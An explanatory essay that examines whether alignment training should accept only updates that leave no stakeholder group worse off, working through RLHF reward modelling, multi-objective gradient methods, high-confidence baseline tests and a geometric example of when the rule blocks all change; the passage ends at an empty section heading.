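# Should Alignment Training Accept Only Updates That Leave No Stakeholder Worse Off?

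## What does the rule require, and why would anyone want it?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt. It learns from an enormous body of human writing and, without further training, tends to reproduce whatever that writing contains, including abuse and falsehood. Developers therefore add a later stage, called alignment training, to make its answers more helpful, less harmful or otherwise closer to what people want. This stage relies heavily on human judgments, and people disagree. For example, some want a warning attached to medical advice, while others find the warning patronising.

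An update that pleases one group may displease another, so a developer must decide whether to keep it. Under the Pareto rule, the developer accepts an update only if it leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, relative to a stated baseline. The baseline may be the current model, an earlier model or a list of scores. The parties are usually groups of people, though a developer can also apply the rule to measured values such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The rule is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who compared states of an economy without adding up different people's satisfaction.

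### From comparisons to behaviour

The dominant method of alignment training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps. First, human annotators rank possible answers by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. Second, if several annotators ranked the same answers, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, they train a second model, the reward model, to score any possible answer in line with the rankings. Fourth, they adjust the language model, called the policy in this role, to make high-scoring answers more likely.

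A single comparison carries little information. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) repeatedly uses an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments, in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. The comparison records the question, the two answers and the choice, but not how much better the chosen answer was.

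The reward model supplies numbers. It gives answer y to question x a score r(x, y), and the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person chooses y over z with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores mean that an annotator is equally likely to pick either answer, and a gap of 2 means that they pick the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time. Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Suppose that 80 of 100 annotators prefer an answer with a warning and 20 prefer the same answer without one. The best-fitting gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in favour of the warning. The 20 dissenters narrow the gap, but everyone shares one scale, and the answer they rejected scores higher on it.

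The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty if the policy drifts too far from a reference copy. In the example, the policy moves towards the warning for all 100 people. The reward model is also only a proxy for what people prefer, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. If a developer trains the policy too hard to raise its score, the score can keep rising while people's actual liking for the answers levels off or falls.

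### The rule as a formula

Write the scores of a model M as a vector s(M) = (s₁, …, sₙ), with one entry for each party, and the baseline scores as b = (b₁, …, bₙ). The developer accepts an updated model M′ if and only if

sᵢ(M′) ≥ bᵢ for every i, and sⱼ(M′) > bⱼ for at least one j.

With a baseline of (60, 70, 50), an update that scores (60, 70, 51) passes and one that scores (90, 95, 49) fails, because no gain in the other scores can make up for the drop in the third. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) defines the same condition for groups of users, with a baseline model in place of b, and makes it the aim of its training method.

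Taken literally, the condition rejects a model for even a tiny loss. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, on simulated users who prefer different writing styles, their method raised the reward model's accuracy for minority users from 31.47% to 74.47%, compared with a standard reward model. Accuracy for the majority fell from 78.76% to 78.72%. A developer applying the rule to those figures would have to reject the new model because of a loss of 0.04 percentage points. Practical versions therefore include a tolerance, the largest measured loss that the rule ignores. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026), for example, lets each category of task fall below its baseline by up to a fixed amount. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. Zhao and colleagues built their method on a personalised reward model whose majority accuracy was 78.40%, and against that baseline the new model passes without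 any tolerance.

The formula leaves open what the scores measure. Zhao and colleagues score the reward model by how well it predicts which of two answers a member of the group would choose. A developer could instead score the policy by how satisfied each group is with the answers it gets. A group can gain on one measure and not on the other. For example, a reward model that takes the user into account may predict perfectly that one group likes warnings and another dislikes them, while a policy that gives everybody the same answer still disappoints one of them. Satisfaction is closer to what people mean by being worse off than accuracy is, since accuracy only measures whether the system has registered a group's preferences. But satisfaction ratings have to come from the people themselves or from a trusted stand-in, because the policy exploits the reward model's errors during training, which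 makes that model's scores unreliable.

### Improvement, optimality and the axiom for rankings

Three different ideas carry Pareto's name, and arguments about the rule go wrong when they run together.

To identify a Pareto improvement, we compare two states. Miller (1998), in *Pareto principle*, imagines a group that has shared out a basket of fruit. If somebody enjoys their share more after a swap and nobody enjoys theirs less, the swap is a Pareto improvement. Under the principle, people should keep swapping until no such swap remains.

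They stop at a Pareto optimal state, where nobody can gain any more unless someone else loses. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which treats fair machine learning as a bargaining problem, gives the standard definition for groups and calls the set of all such points the Pareto frontier. Pareto optimality is a much weaker recommendation than it sounds. If one person holds the whole basket and likes every piece of fruit in it, that is Pareto optimal too. An even split may also be Pareto optimal, but moving to it from the first state is not a Pareto improvement, because the person with the basket loses. A developer who only wanted a Pareto optimal model could move to any point on the frontier, at anyone's expense, whereas the Pareto rule forbids most of those moves.

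The Pareto axiom, finally, requires a ranking to place y above z if everyone prefers y to z. It involves no baseline or update. Ordinary reward-model training can violate even this modest requirement. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as voters, each of which ranks the possible answers. Building on a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues, they describe how a trained reward model can score answer A above answer B even though A is less helpful and more toxic.

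Hollender and Kraiczy's smallest example has one voter and three answers, represented as points on a plane. Answer a is at (1, 0), b is at (0, 0), and c is slightly above and to the left of b. The voter ranks a first, then c, then b. The reward model scores the answers along a single direction, represented by an arrow of fixed length. Because a is far from both b and c, scoring the two comparisons that involve a correctly and confidently reduces the training loss a great deal. The comparison between b and c contributes almost nothing because they are so close together. The best arrow therefore points nearly straight at a, which gives c a lower score than b even though no voter disputes that c is better. With several voters, the length doesn't have to be fixed, because their disagreements penalise large scores and can have a similar effect. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can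 persist for polynomial reward models of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. For linear reward models, they show that the axiom holds in an idealised setting where the comparisons have equal length and are spread evenly over all directions.

Applied to people's satisfaction, the Pareto rule would provide a backstop here. If a faulty reward model pushed the policy towards answers that every group liked less, the groups' scores would fall and the developer would reject the update. But the axiom does not imply the rule. Suppose that nine groups prefer y and one prefers z. The axiom then permits either ranking. In the corresponding case for the rule, where nine groups gain from an update and one loses, there is a definite verdict, and it is to keep the baseline. One can accept the axiom, which is hard to object to, and reject the rule. (Hollender and Kraiczy use "Pareto optimality"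 as their name for the axiom, which does not help.)

### When groups and dimensions disagree

The group version and the dimension version of the rule can give opposite verdicts on the same update. Take one that adds 4 points to helpfulness and takes 1 point from harmlessness. One group of users gives the two values weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The change for each group is

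0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3 and 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.

Both groups gain, even the one that cares more about harmlessness, so the group version accepts the update. The dimension version rejects it because harmlessness fell.

The reverse happens when a group dislikes one of the dimensions. For example, security researchers who test software for flaws may find that a higher harmlessness score mostly means more refusals, so their weights might be 0.5 for helpfulness and −0.5 for harmlessness. An update that adds 1 to helpfulness and 3 to harmlessness raises both dimensions, so the dimension version accepts it. But the researchers' score changes by 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so the group version rejects it. If no group gives any dimension a negative weight, this conflict cannot arise, because an update that lowers no dimension cannot lower any group's weighted score. The dimension version is then the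 stricter of the two.

The better version for a developer depends on whom the scores leave out. The group version defers to the trade-offs that people make for themselves, which seems right when nobody outside the groups is affected. But harmlessness often protects people outside the groups. The victim of a fraud that a model helped to plan was probably not among the raters, and users' satisfaction does not reflect that person's loss. The dimension version is the natural choice for safety checks, where Hamm and Zhang hold that gains elsewhere cannot make up for a large loss.

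### What an average can hide

The most practical argument for the rule is that the usual alternative, a single average, can look good while some people do badly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct an extreme example. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong about both, but its prediction for the whole population, 50%, is exactly right.

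Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested the effect in a small simulation. They created three groups of 20 artificial raters. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical, formal answers, and raters followed their group's taste 80 to 85% of the time. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. The researchers trained one reward model on the pooled comparisons of three quarters of the raters and tested it on the rest. It predicted 46.9% of choices correctly overall, 56.2% for the best-served group, and 41.2% and 40.3% for the other two. When the researchers sorted the comparisons into three clusters and trained a separate reward model on each, overall accuracy rose to 67.9% and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 points to 9.6.

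All three groups gained from the change, so by this measure it was a Pareto improvement. The experiment illustrates that one scorer cannot fit contradictory tastes, but it is weak evidence that majorities outweigh minorities. Gopinadh and colleagues label the best-served group the majority and the others minorities, yet all three had 20 members, so group size cannot explain the gap. The pooled model, a simple logistic regression on numerical summaries of the text, was less accurate overall than a coin toss, which suggests it had learned very little that carried over to new raters. The researchers also trained no policy, so the experiment did not show a language model treating anyone worse.

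Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence, because their groups actually differ in size. In one of their datasets, the minority is the 15% of simulated users whose preferences the fewest others share. A standard reward model trained on everyone's choices was right 87.88% of the time for the majority and 56.67% for the minority. In the writing-style data, 60% of users prefer an academic style, 25% prefer a business style, and three other styles have 5% each. Overall accuracy there was 71.67%, with 78.76% for the two larger groups and 31.47% for the three small ones, which improved so much under the new method. For users in these small groups, the reward model does worse than random guessing. It ranks the wrong answer first about two times in three, and a policy trained on it would tend to move away from what they want.

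These users are also simulated, and real people's tastes may not divide so neatly. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on the pooled choices of real raters, drawn from 1,391 PRISM participants in 75 countries, correctly predicted 64.00% of the choices made by people outside its training data. With that many errors, some groups could be badly served, but the average doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in a few groups or spread across everyone.

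How much the errors matter depends on the annotators' role. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects that averaging treats disagreement as noise, and that the errors accumulate, so a user with minority tastes in formality, level of detail and style gets a model that is wrong in all three respects. Coyne's distinctions suggest that this objection has less force if annotators only extend the designers' judgment to new cases, since a dissenting annotator may simply have made a mistake. It has more force if they represent the public or have some authority of their own over how the model behaves, because their disagreement is then part of what the developer set out to learn. The case for protecting groups assumes that annotators have something like one of these last two roles.

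### Comparisons and claims

An average also requires the developer to weigh one group's gain against another's loss, and it is not obvious what would make that weighing correct. Economists faced the same problem in the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, John Hicks, Nicholas Kaldor and others gave up comparing how much satisfaction different people get, which left them with only the Pareto principle. It settled few questions, because most public policies hurt somebody, and they soon looked for tests that would settle more.

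Under the Bradley–Terry model used in RLHF, a gap of 2 between two scores means that a group picks one answer about 88% of the time, not that it cares a lot. People may agree almost unanimously about something trivial and split evenly over something that matters deeply to all of them. Adding scores across groups therefore treats consistency of choice as strength of feeling. The Pareto rule avoids this because it needs only the direction of each change. If a developer multiplied one group's scores by ten, or stretched them in any other way that kept their order, the rule would still accept the same updates, but a decision based on the average score might change. Tolerating small losses weakens this advantage, since somebody must then decide how large a loss is negligible for each group, which involves a kind of comparison between groups.

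There is also a moral argument for the rule. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism, by summing everyone's welfare, ignores "the separateness of persons": a benefit to one person does not compensate another for a loss. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism builds on this thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, contractualists judge a principle by the objections that individuals could raise to it, taken one at a time, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh a serious one. An update that made answers slightly livelier for millions of users but unintelligible through a screen reader would be hard to justify to a blind user, however large the total gain. *A Matter of Principle?*, by Keeling and Iason Gabriel, similarly argues that developers must be able to justify how an AI system operates to the people its actions influence.

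Neither argument fully supports the Pareto rule. Keeling and Gabriel recommend fair processes for choosing principles, which is a much weaker demand than a veto for every group. Under contractualism, I cannot reasonably reject a principle that burdens me if every alternative would burden someone else more. Leaving the model as it is is surely one of those alternatives. So a group that would lose a little from an update has only a weak complaint if another group would suffer badly without it, yet the Pareto rule would let the first group block the update.

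### Three groups on a plane

A small example will make these conflicts easier to follow. Describe a model's behaviour by two numbers from 0 to 10. The first is caution, meaning how readily the model warns or declines; the second is directness, meaning how bluntly it states its view. Each possible model is then a point on a plane. There are three groups of users, and each has an ideal point:

| Group | Caution | Directness | What the group wants |
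|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | few warnings, a gentle manner |
| B | 8 | 2 | many warnings, a gentle manner |
| C | 5 | 8 | some warnings, a blunt manner |

Each group wants the model as near its ideal as possible. If the model is at (x, y) and the ideal at (p, q), the group's score is minus the distance between them, −√((x − p)² + (y − q)²). For example, a model at (9, 9) is too cautious and too blunt for everyone. An update that moves it to (7, 6) reduces its distance from A's ideal from 9.90 to 6.40, from B's ideal from 7.07 to 4.12, and from C's ideal from 4.12 to 2.83. All three groups are better off, so the developer accepts the update. Only the group version of the rule makes sense here, because more caution or directness is not always better. A would like less caution than B, and both would like less directness than C.

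At many other points on the plane, every step towards one group's ideal is a step away from another's, so the rule would keep the model where it is. The worry about entrenchment is that a rule that stops majorities from sacrificing minorities may also preserve whatever behaviour the initial model happened to have, good or bad.

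## How can a training process enforce the rule?

Training changes a model in thousands of small steps. A developer who adopts the Pareto rule can apply it before, during or after those steps, and the guarantees differ a great deal. Before training, the developer can keep only the human comparisons on which all groups agree. During training, the developer can calculate each step so that it helps every party. The developer can also train without the rule and then compare the finished policy with the baseline.

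### In each gradient step

A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The gradient of an objective, such as one group's score or the helpfulness score, is a list of how fast that score rises as each parameter increases. If g is the gradient and the developer takes a small step of size η in direction d, the score changes by about η(g · d), where g · d means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The score therefore rises if g · d is positive and falls if it is negative.

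In a model with two parameters and two objectives, the objectives' gradients might be g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Ordinary training on the total score adds the gradients and moves the parameters in direction (2, 1). Per unit of step size, the first objective changes by 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6 and the second by −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −1, so the total rises while the second objective gets worse.

Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, showed how to construct a direction that improves every objective at once. The algorithm considers all weighted averages of the gradients, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1, and moves along the shortest. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep neural networks, mainly for image recognition. With two objectives, the weight on g₁ has a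 simple formula:

α = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / |g₂ − g₁|², cut off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.

In the example, α = 5/17, so the direction is 5/17 of g₁ plus 12/17 of g₂, which is (3/17, 12/17), or about (0.18, 0.71). Its dot product with each gradient is 9/17, about 0.53, so both objectives improve by the same amount.

To see why, we can draw the two gradients as arrows from the origin. Their weighted averages form the line segment between the tips, and the shortest average is the point on the segment nearest the origin. The line from the origin to that point meets the segment at a right angle, so both tips lie equally far in that line's direction. With this protection, however, the first objective improves only about a quarter as fast as it would if training followed the sum with steps of equal length.

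Sometimes the shortest average is zero. If the second gradient were (−1, 0), for example, weights of 1/4 and 3/4 would cancel the two exactly, so any small step that helped one objective would hurt the other. The model is then Pareto stationary, meaning that no small step improves every objective, and the algorithm stops. Every Pareto optimal model is Pareto stationary, but the reverse does not hold. A large change might still benefit everyone, and the gradients would not reveal it because they describe only the effects of small changes.

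The guarantee for each step is just as local. It is also first-order, which means that it treats each score as a straight slope. Real scores curve. Suppose that no gradient changes by more than κ per unit of distance moved. A step of size η along the shortest average d then changes each score by at least

η|d|²(1 − κη/2).

This is positive only if η is below 2/κ. With κ = 4 and η = 1 in the example, the formula allows either objective to fall by 0.53, even though both slopes are positive. Developers rarely know κ for a language model. They also estimate the gradients from a small batch of prompts, so a step that helps every group on the batch may hurt one of them on other prompts.

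### Versions for language models

Because the algorithm gives every objective the same gain, an objective near its maximum slows progress on the others. Its gradient is short, and the shortest average lies close to it. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by dividing each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before finding the shortest average. In the example, dividing by length gives the direction (0.15, 0.35), which raises the first objective by 0.44 and the second by 0.21, in proportion to the lengths of their original gradients.

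Li and colleagues tested this method, GAPO, on Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. They compared it with training on a single objective, with plain multiple-gradient descent, and with Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. On the test prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, they obtained these average scores:

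| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Share of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.64% |
| GAPO, dividing by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |

With the initial model as the baseline, the dimension version of the rule rejects both single-objective policies and accepts the policies trained with GAPO and multiple-gradient descent. Safe RLHF raised the average harmlessness score by 0.05 but lowered the share of harmless answers by almost a percentage point, so whether the rule accepts it depends on which of the two the developer measures. These scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, but GPT-4o, which Li and colleagues used as a separate judge,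 also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF.

This is good evidence that the method finds Pareto improvements in practice, but the theorem behind it doesn't fully cover the version the researchers ran. Storing a full gradient for every objective takes too much memory, so they used only the gradients of the model's last layer. The gradients of two objectives can be compatible in the last layer but conflict in the rest of the network, so a step may make one objective worse.

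He and Maghsudi (2025) estimate, in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, that finding the shortest average takes about a trillion operations per step with 10 objectives and 10 billion parameters. Their method, PAMA, avoids this calculation by working with advantages. An advantage is a number for how much better a choice of word turned out than expected on one objective. PAMA replaces negative advantages with zero, then looks for the weighted average of the advantages that is closest to zero. For a single choice, that is the smallest advantage, so the method in effect reinforces only what is better than expected on every objective. If a word has advantages of 2 and 0.5, training reinforces it with strength 0.5. If the advantages are 2 and −1, the second becomes zero and training leaves the word alone.

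He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, but their derivation leaves out the averaging over many choices. For a single choice, all the objectives' gradients lie along the same line, which makes conflicts easy to detect, but across a batch they point in many directions. I doubt that the simple formula still ensures a gain for everyone in that case. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews that scored well on both sentiment and length. Over eight runs, PAMA did better on both than a fixed weighted sum. A variant of multiple-gradient descent that needs less computation showed no advantage over the weighted sum, so the theoretical guarantee of that approach does not always lead to better results.

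In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train without a reward model. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy to fit human comparisons directly, and they give each objective its own set of comparisons. Their method, RACO, averages the objectives' gradients using the developer's chosen weights, then shifts this average towards the direction that is best for the worst-served objective. The shift can be no longer than a fixed fraction of the average's length, and a cap stops any objective from counting for more in the correction than the developer intended.

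Because the shift is limited, an update can still make one objective worse, which the Pareto rule forbids. Chen and colleagues used a fraction of 0.4 for several of their models. With that fraction, the two gradients from before and equal weights, the first objective gains 2.05 and the second gains 0.13. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first gains 4.73 but the second loses 0.75, compared with a loss of 2 without the correction. The convergence theorem likewise guarantees progress only on the weighted total, not on each objective.

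In practice the correction was often enough. Chen and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. The two conflicted in 60% of their 92,858 examples, because annotators preferred the longer summary. They then used 2,000 held-out pairs to measure how strongly each trained model favoured the better summary and the shorter one. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO and two competing methods all improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

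### At the choice of a whole policy

A developer who tests only the finished policy doesn't need to trust these calculations. The main difficulty is that test scores are estimates. Suppose a group's average score rises by 0.5 on 100 test prompts, and the changes on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 4. The one-sided 90% lower confidence limit for the true change is then about −0.02, so the developer can't rule out a loss. With 400 prompts and the same average, the limit rises to 0.24 and the update passes. If the developer must protect ten such groups and keep the overall risk of a mistake at 10%, each group needs a stricter test, and the limit drops to 0.03. A new model can therefore fail for lack of data even when it leaves nobody worse off.

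Seldonian algorithms, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, build such a test into training. The user specifies an undesirable behaviour and the largest acceptable probability δ that the algorithm returns a model that exhibits it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. The method sets aside some of the prompts, trains a candidate model on the rest to be as helpful as possible within a margin of safety, and uses the held-out prompts to calculate an upper confidence limit on its harmfulness. If the limit is above the permitted level, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the developer decides what to do next, which may mean going back to the base model.

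The permitted level of harm here is a fixed number, so a candidate can pass even if it is more harmful than its predecessor. To enforce the Pareto rule, the developer would have to test the difference from the baseline separately for each party. The experiments also provide little evidence of how well the test rejects unsafe candidates. In 30 trials on a small model with δ = 0.1, Chittepu and colleagues never got an unsafe model, but every candidate passed, so the test never had to reject one. Thirty trials without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. In a separate experiment with one run at each of five harm limits, their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

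Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, do compare each objective with a baseline. They assume that an existing policy has left a record of its actions and of several kinds of reward, and that the user has chosen weights for the rewards. If Jₖ(π) is the expected total of reward k under policy π, π₀ is the baseline policy and D is the record, they look for the policy with the highest weighted total that satisfies

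P(Jₖ(π) − Jₖ(π₀) > −ζ for every k, given D) > 1 − δ.

Here ζ is a tolerance. The first of the two algorithms stays close to the baseline in situations with little data and, elsewhere, allows only changes that look at least as good on every reward. The baseline always satisfies these conditions, so the algorithm returns it when nothing better qualifies. The second algorithm estimates each reward from held-out data and requires a lower confidence limit to reach the baseline's level.

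The formal guarantee for that first algorithm is loose. It permits a loss of up to εv/(1 − γ), where ε limits the departure from the baseline, v is the highest value that any situation can have, and γ is the weight on future rewards. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the smallest of its three fixed settings in the tests, the permitted loss equals v. Evidence that the algorithm prevents losses must therefore come mostly from the experiments.

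In the first experiment, an agent had to cross a ten-by-ten grid quickly while avoiding pits. Satija and colleagues generated 100 such grids, varied the quality of the baseline and the amount of data, and counted a failure whenever the new policy was slower than the baseline or entered more pits. Both of their algorithms stayed below the allowed failure rate of 10% even with very little data, whereas maximising the weighted total failed often regardless of the amount of data. A third approach, which checked each reward but ignored the uncertainty in the estimates, failed often with little data and less often with more.

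They also used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One reward was survival, and the other penalised treatments that doctors had rarely given. On a scale from −100 to 100, the doctors' own decisions scored 64.78 for survival, with a rare-treatment penalty of 13.58. Maximising survival alone raised the estimated survival score to 97.68 but doubled the penalty to 27.64. When the first algorithm put all the weight on survival but had to follow the rule, it scored only 66.11, with a penalty of 13.42. When the researchers gave both rewards equal weight, the same algorithm found a policy that scored 86.77, with a penalty of only 2.53. This policy beats the doctors on both counts, so the rule would also have allowed it in the previous run, but the search didn't find it. All these figures are estimates from past records, and the researchers warn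 against using the policies on patients.

When many candidates are tested, one may pass by luck. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, address this problem for companies that want to improve one outcome, the goal, without damaging others, the guardrails. Each guardrail has a tolerance, set as a fraction of the baseline's value. A company could choose a candidate on half of the data and test it on the other half, but the result then depends heavily on how the data are split. It could also test every candidate on all the data, with a correction that makes each test stricter as the number of candidates grows. SNPL first makes a shortlist, adding enough random noise that no single observation can affect the list much. It can then test the shortlist on all the data with a milder correction. If no candidate passes, it returns the baseline.

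Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on data from an experiment in which a technology company sent text messages to users. They had 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 observations. User retention was not allowed to fall, but the cost of the messages could rise by up to 50%, so the Pareto rule fully protected only retention. In 300 simulations with 12,000 observations each, SNPL found an acceptable policy 99.3% of the time, compared with 34% for the best alternative, and never returned a policy that broke a guardrail. But this advantage depends on noisy data. In an artificial example with clearer differences between 2,500 candidates, SNPL found an acceptable policy in only 20% of runs, compared with 54% for the simple correction.

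None of these baseline comparisons involved a language model. Satija and colleagues' first algorithm needs a short list of possible situations and actions, which open-ended conversation doesn't have. The final test is much easier to apply to conversation because it requires only each group's scores for the old and new policies.

### In the data

The remaining option is to remove the conflict before training starts, by using only comparisons on which every group agrees. If every group prefers answer y to answer z, training the model towards y seems safe. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to use only such comparisons, although the paper was not about protecting each group.

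Shirali and colleagues divide people into types, each with its own reward function, and look for a single policy that maximises the average reward across types. DPO on pooled comparisons does not find this policy. In one of their examples, the first type strongly favours long summaries, the second strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers a medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO favours medium ones because they win more comparisons. The paper proves that no method can recover the ranking by average reward if the comparisons are anonymous.

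The solution they examine is to have someone from every type judge every pair of answers. Let Δᵤ be the amount by which type u's reward for y exceeds its reward for z. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that type u chooses y over z are e^(Δᵤ). If the types choose independently, the odds that a unanimous verdict favours y are the product of their separate odds:

e^(Δ₁) × e^(Δ₂) × … × e^(Δₙ) = e^(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ).

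The exponent is n times the average difference in reward. Unanimous comparisons therefore contain exactly the information the developer needs, and a slightly modified DPO can extract it. Shirali and colleagues call its training loss consistent because it leads to the right policy with enough data. They also prove that, with more than three types, every consistent loss of this direct kind must ignore the comparisons on which people disagree.

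Discarding comparisons on which the types disagree wastes a lot of data. If three types are indifferent between two answers and choose at random, they agree a quarter of the time, so each usable comparison requires an average of 12 judgments. Ten types would agree once in 512 comparisons, so each usable one would require an average of 5,120. Agreement would be more common if the types had stronger shared preferences and rarer if they strongly disagreed.

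Shirali and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The trained policy ranked answers in line with the average reward in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. However, they created the training data by drawing new judgments for each pair until all three types agreed. The experiment therefore shows how well unanimous comparisons work once a developer has them, but collecting them this way from real annotators would be expensive. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores would use all the judgments, but it requires more training and storage.

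More importantly, training only on comparisons where every type picks the same answer does not enforce the Pareto rule. Suppose the reward for answer y minus the reward for answer z is 2, 2 and −1 for three types. The third type prefers z and would choose it 73% of the time. Because choices are partly random, all three types pick y in about 21% of cases and all pick z in only 1%. Training on these unanimous comparisons pushes the model strongly towards y, which the third type likes less. A developer could ask each type many times and keep only pairs on which every type reliably prefers the same answer, but training on those pairs would also change the model's answers to other questions, where the types may disagree.

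Only a test of the finished policy enforces the rule over a whole run. It compares the policy at the end of training with the baseline, so it detects losses from any cause, within the stated tolerance and risk of error. It covers only the parties and kinds of prompt that the developer tests. Methods that act on each gradient step would also enforce the rule if every step left nobody worse off, since a chain of such steps cannot harm anyone. In practice they only approximate it, because they rely on finite steps, sampled prompts and shortcuts such as last-layer gradients. Filtering the data is a weaker approximation, because unanimous agreement on one comparison does not determine how the trained model will treat each group. Both approaches can still help a developer find candidate policies that pass the final test.

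## When does the rule keep a model where it started?

In the example with three groups on a plane, the developer could improve a model at (9, 9) for all three groups at once, because (9, 9) lies outside the triangle formed by their ideals. A model at (5, 3) lies inside the triangle, so any change, large or small, moves it further from at least one group's ideal. The Pareto rule therefore keeps it at (5, 3).

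### The exact condition

With more groups, the triangle becomes the convex hull of the ideals. On a plane, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Its points are exactly the weighted averages of the ideals, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) explains, for voters on a committee, that the convex hull is also the set of Pareto optimal points if everyone prefers whichever point is nearer to their own ideal.

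The proof is short. Let the ideals be p₁, …, pₙ and let the model be at a weighted average of them, m = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ. Move the model by any amount v. Its squared distance from group i's ideal changes by

|m + v − pᵢ|² − |m − pᵢ|² = |v|² + 2v · (m − pᵢ).

Averaging these changes with the weights wᵢ gives |v|², because the weighted average of the ideals is m, so the last terms cancel. If this average is above zero, the distance has grown for at least one group.

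For the model at (5, 3), the weights are 5/12 for A, 5/12 for B and 1/6 for C. Moving to (5, 4) increases the squared distance from A's ideal and from B's by 3 each, and reduces the squared distance from C's by 9. The weighted average of these changes is 5/12 × 3 + 5/12 × 3 − 1/6 × 9 = 1, which is the squared length of the move.

If the model starts outside the hull, some update improves it for every stakeholder. Let h be the point of the hull nearest to the model, and let L be the line through h perpendicular to the segment from the model to h. The whole hull lies on L or on the far side of it from the model, so h is nearer than the model to every ideal. The rule therefore blocks every update if and only if the model starts in the convex hull.

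This result assumes that training can produce a model anywhere on the plane, that the rule has no tolerance, and that each group cares equally about caution and directness. With a tolerance of 0.1, the developer could move the model from (5, 3) to (5, 3.28), which is 0.28 nearer to C's ideal and just under 0.1 further from A's and B's. If groups weigh caution and directness differently, the blocked region can have curved edges, but the rule still blocks small steps from any model where some weighted average of the groups' gradients is zero. Such a model is called Pareto stationary.

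### The same groups, different final models

Suppose the model starts at (5, 0), which is too gentle even for A and B. The developer takes small steps straight towards the ideals. The sideways pulls of A and B cancel, so the model moves straight up until it reaches (5, 2), directly between A's and B's ideals, where any further step hurts one of them. A model that starts at (5, 10) is too blunt for everyone and moves straight down, stopping at C's ideal, (5, 8). The groups and the rule are the same in both cases, but the first model ends up gentle and the second very blunt.

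Larger steps give the developer more choice, but they can't bring the two models together. From (5, 0), an update must keep the model within 3.61 of both A's and B's ideals, and no point that close to both has a directness above 4. From (5, 10), the model must stay within 2 of C's ideal, so its directness can't fall below 6. Making each updated model the baseline for the next update, an arrangement Bossert and Suzumura (2007) consider for repeated choices, can't bring the models together either. A chain of updates that each harm nobody can't harm anyone overall, so the same limits apply.

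### How likely is a complete block?

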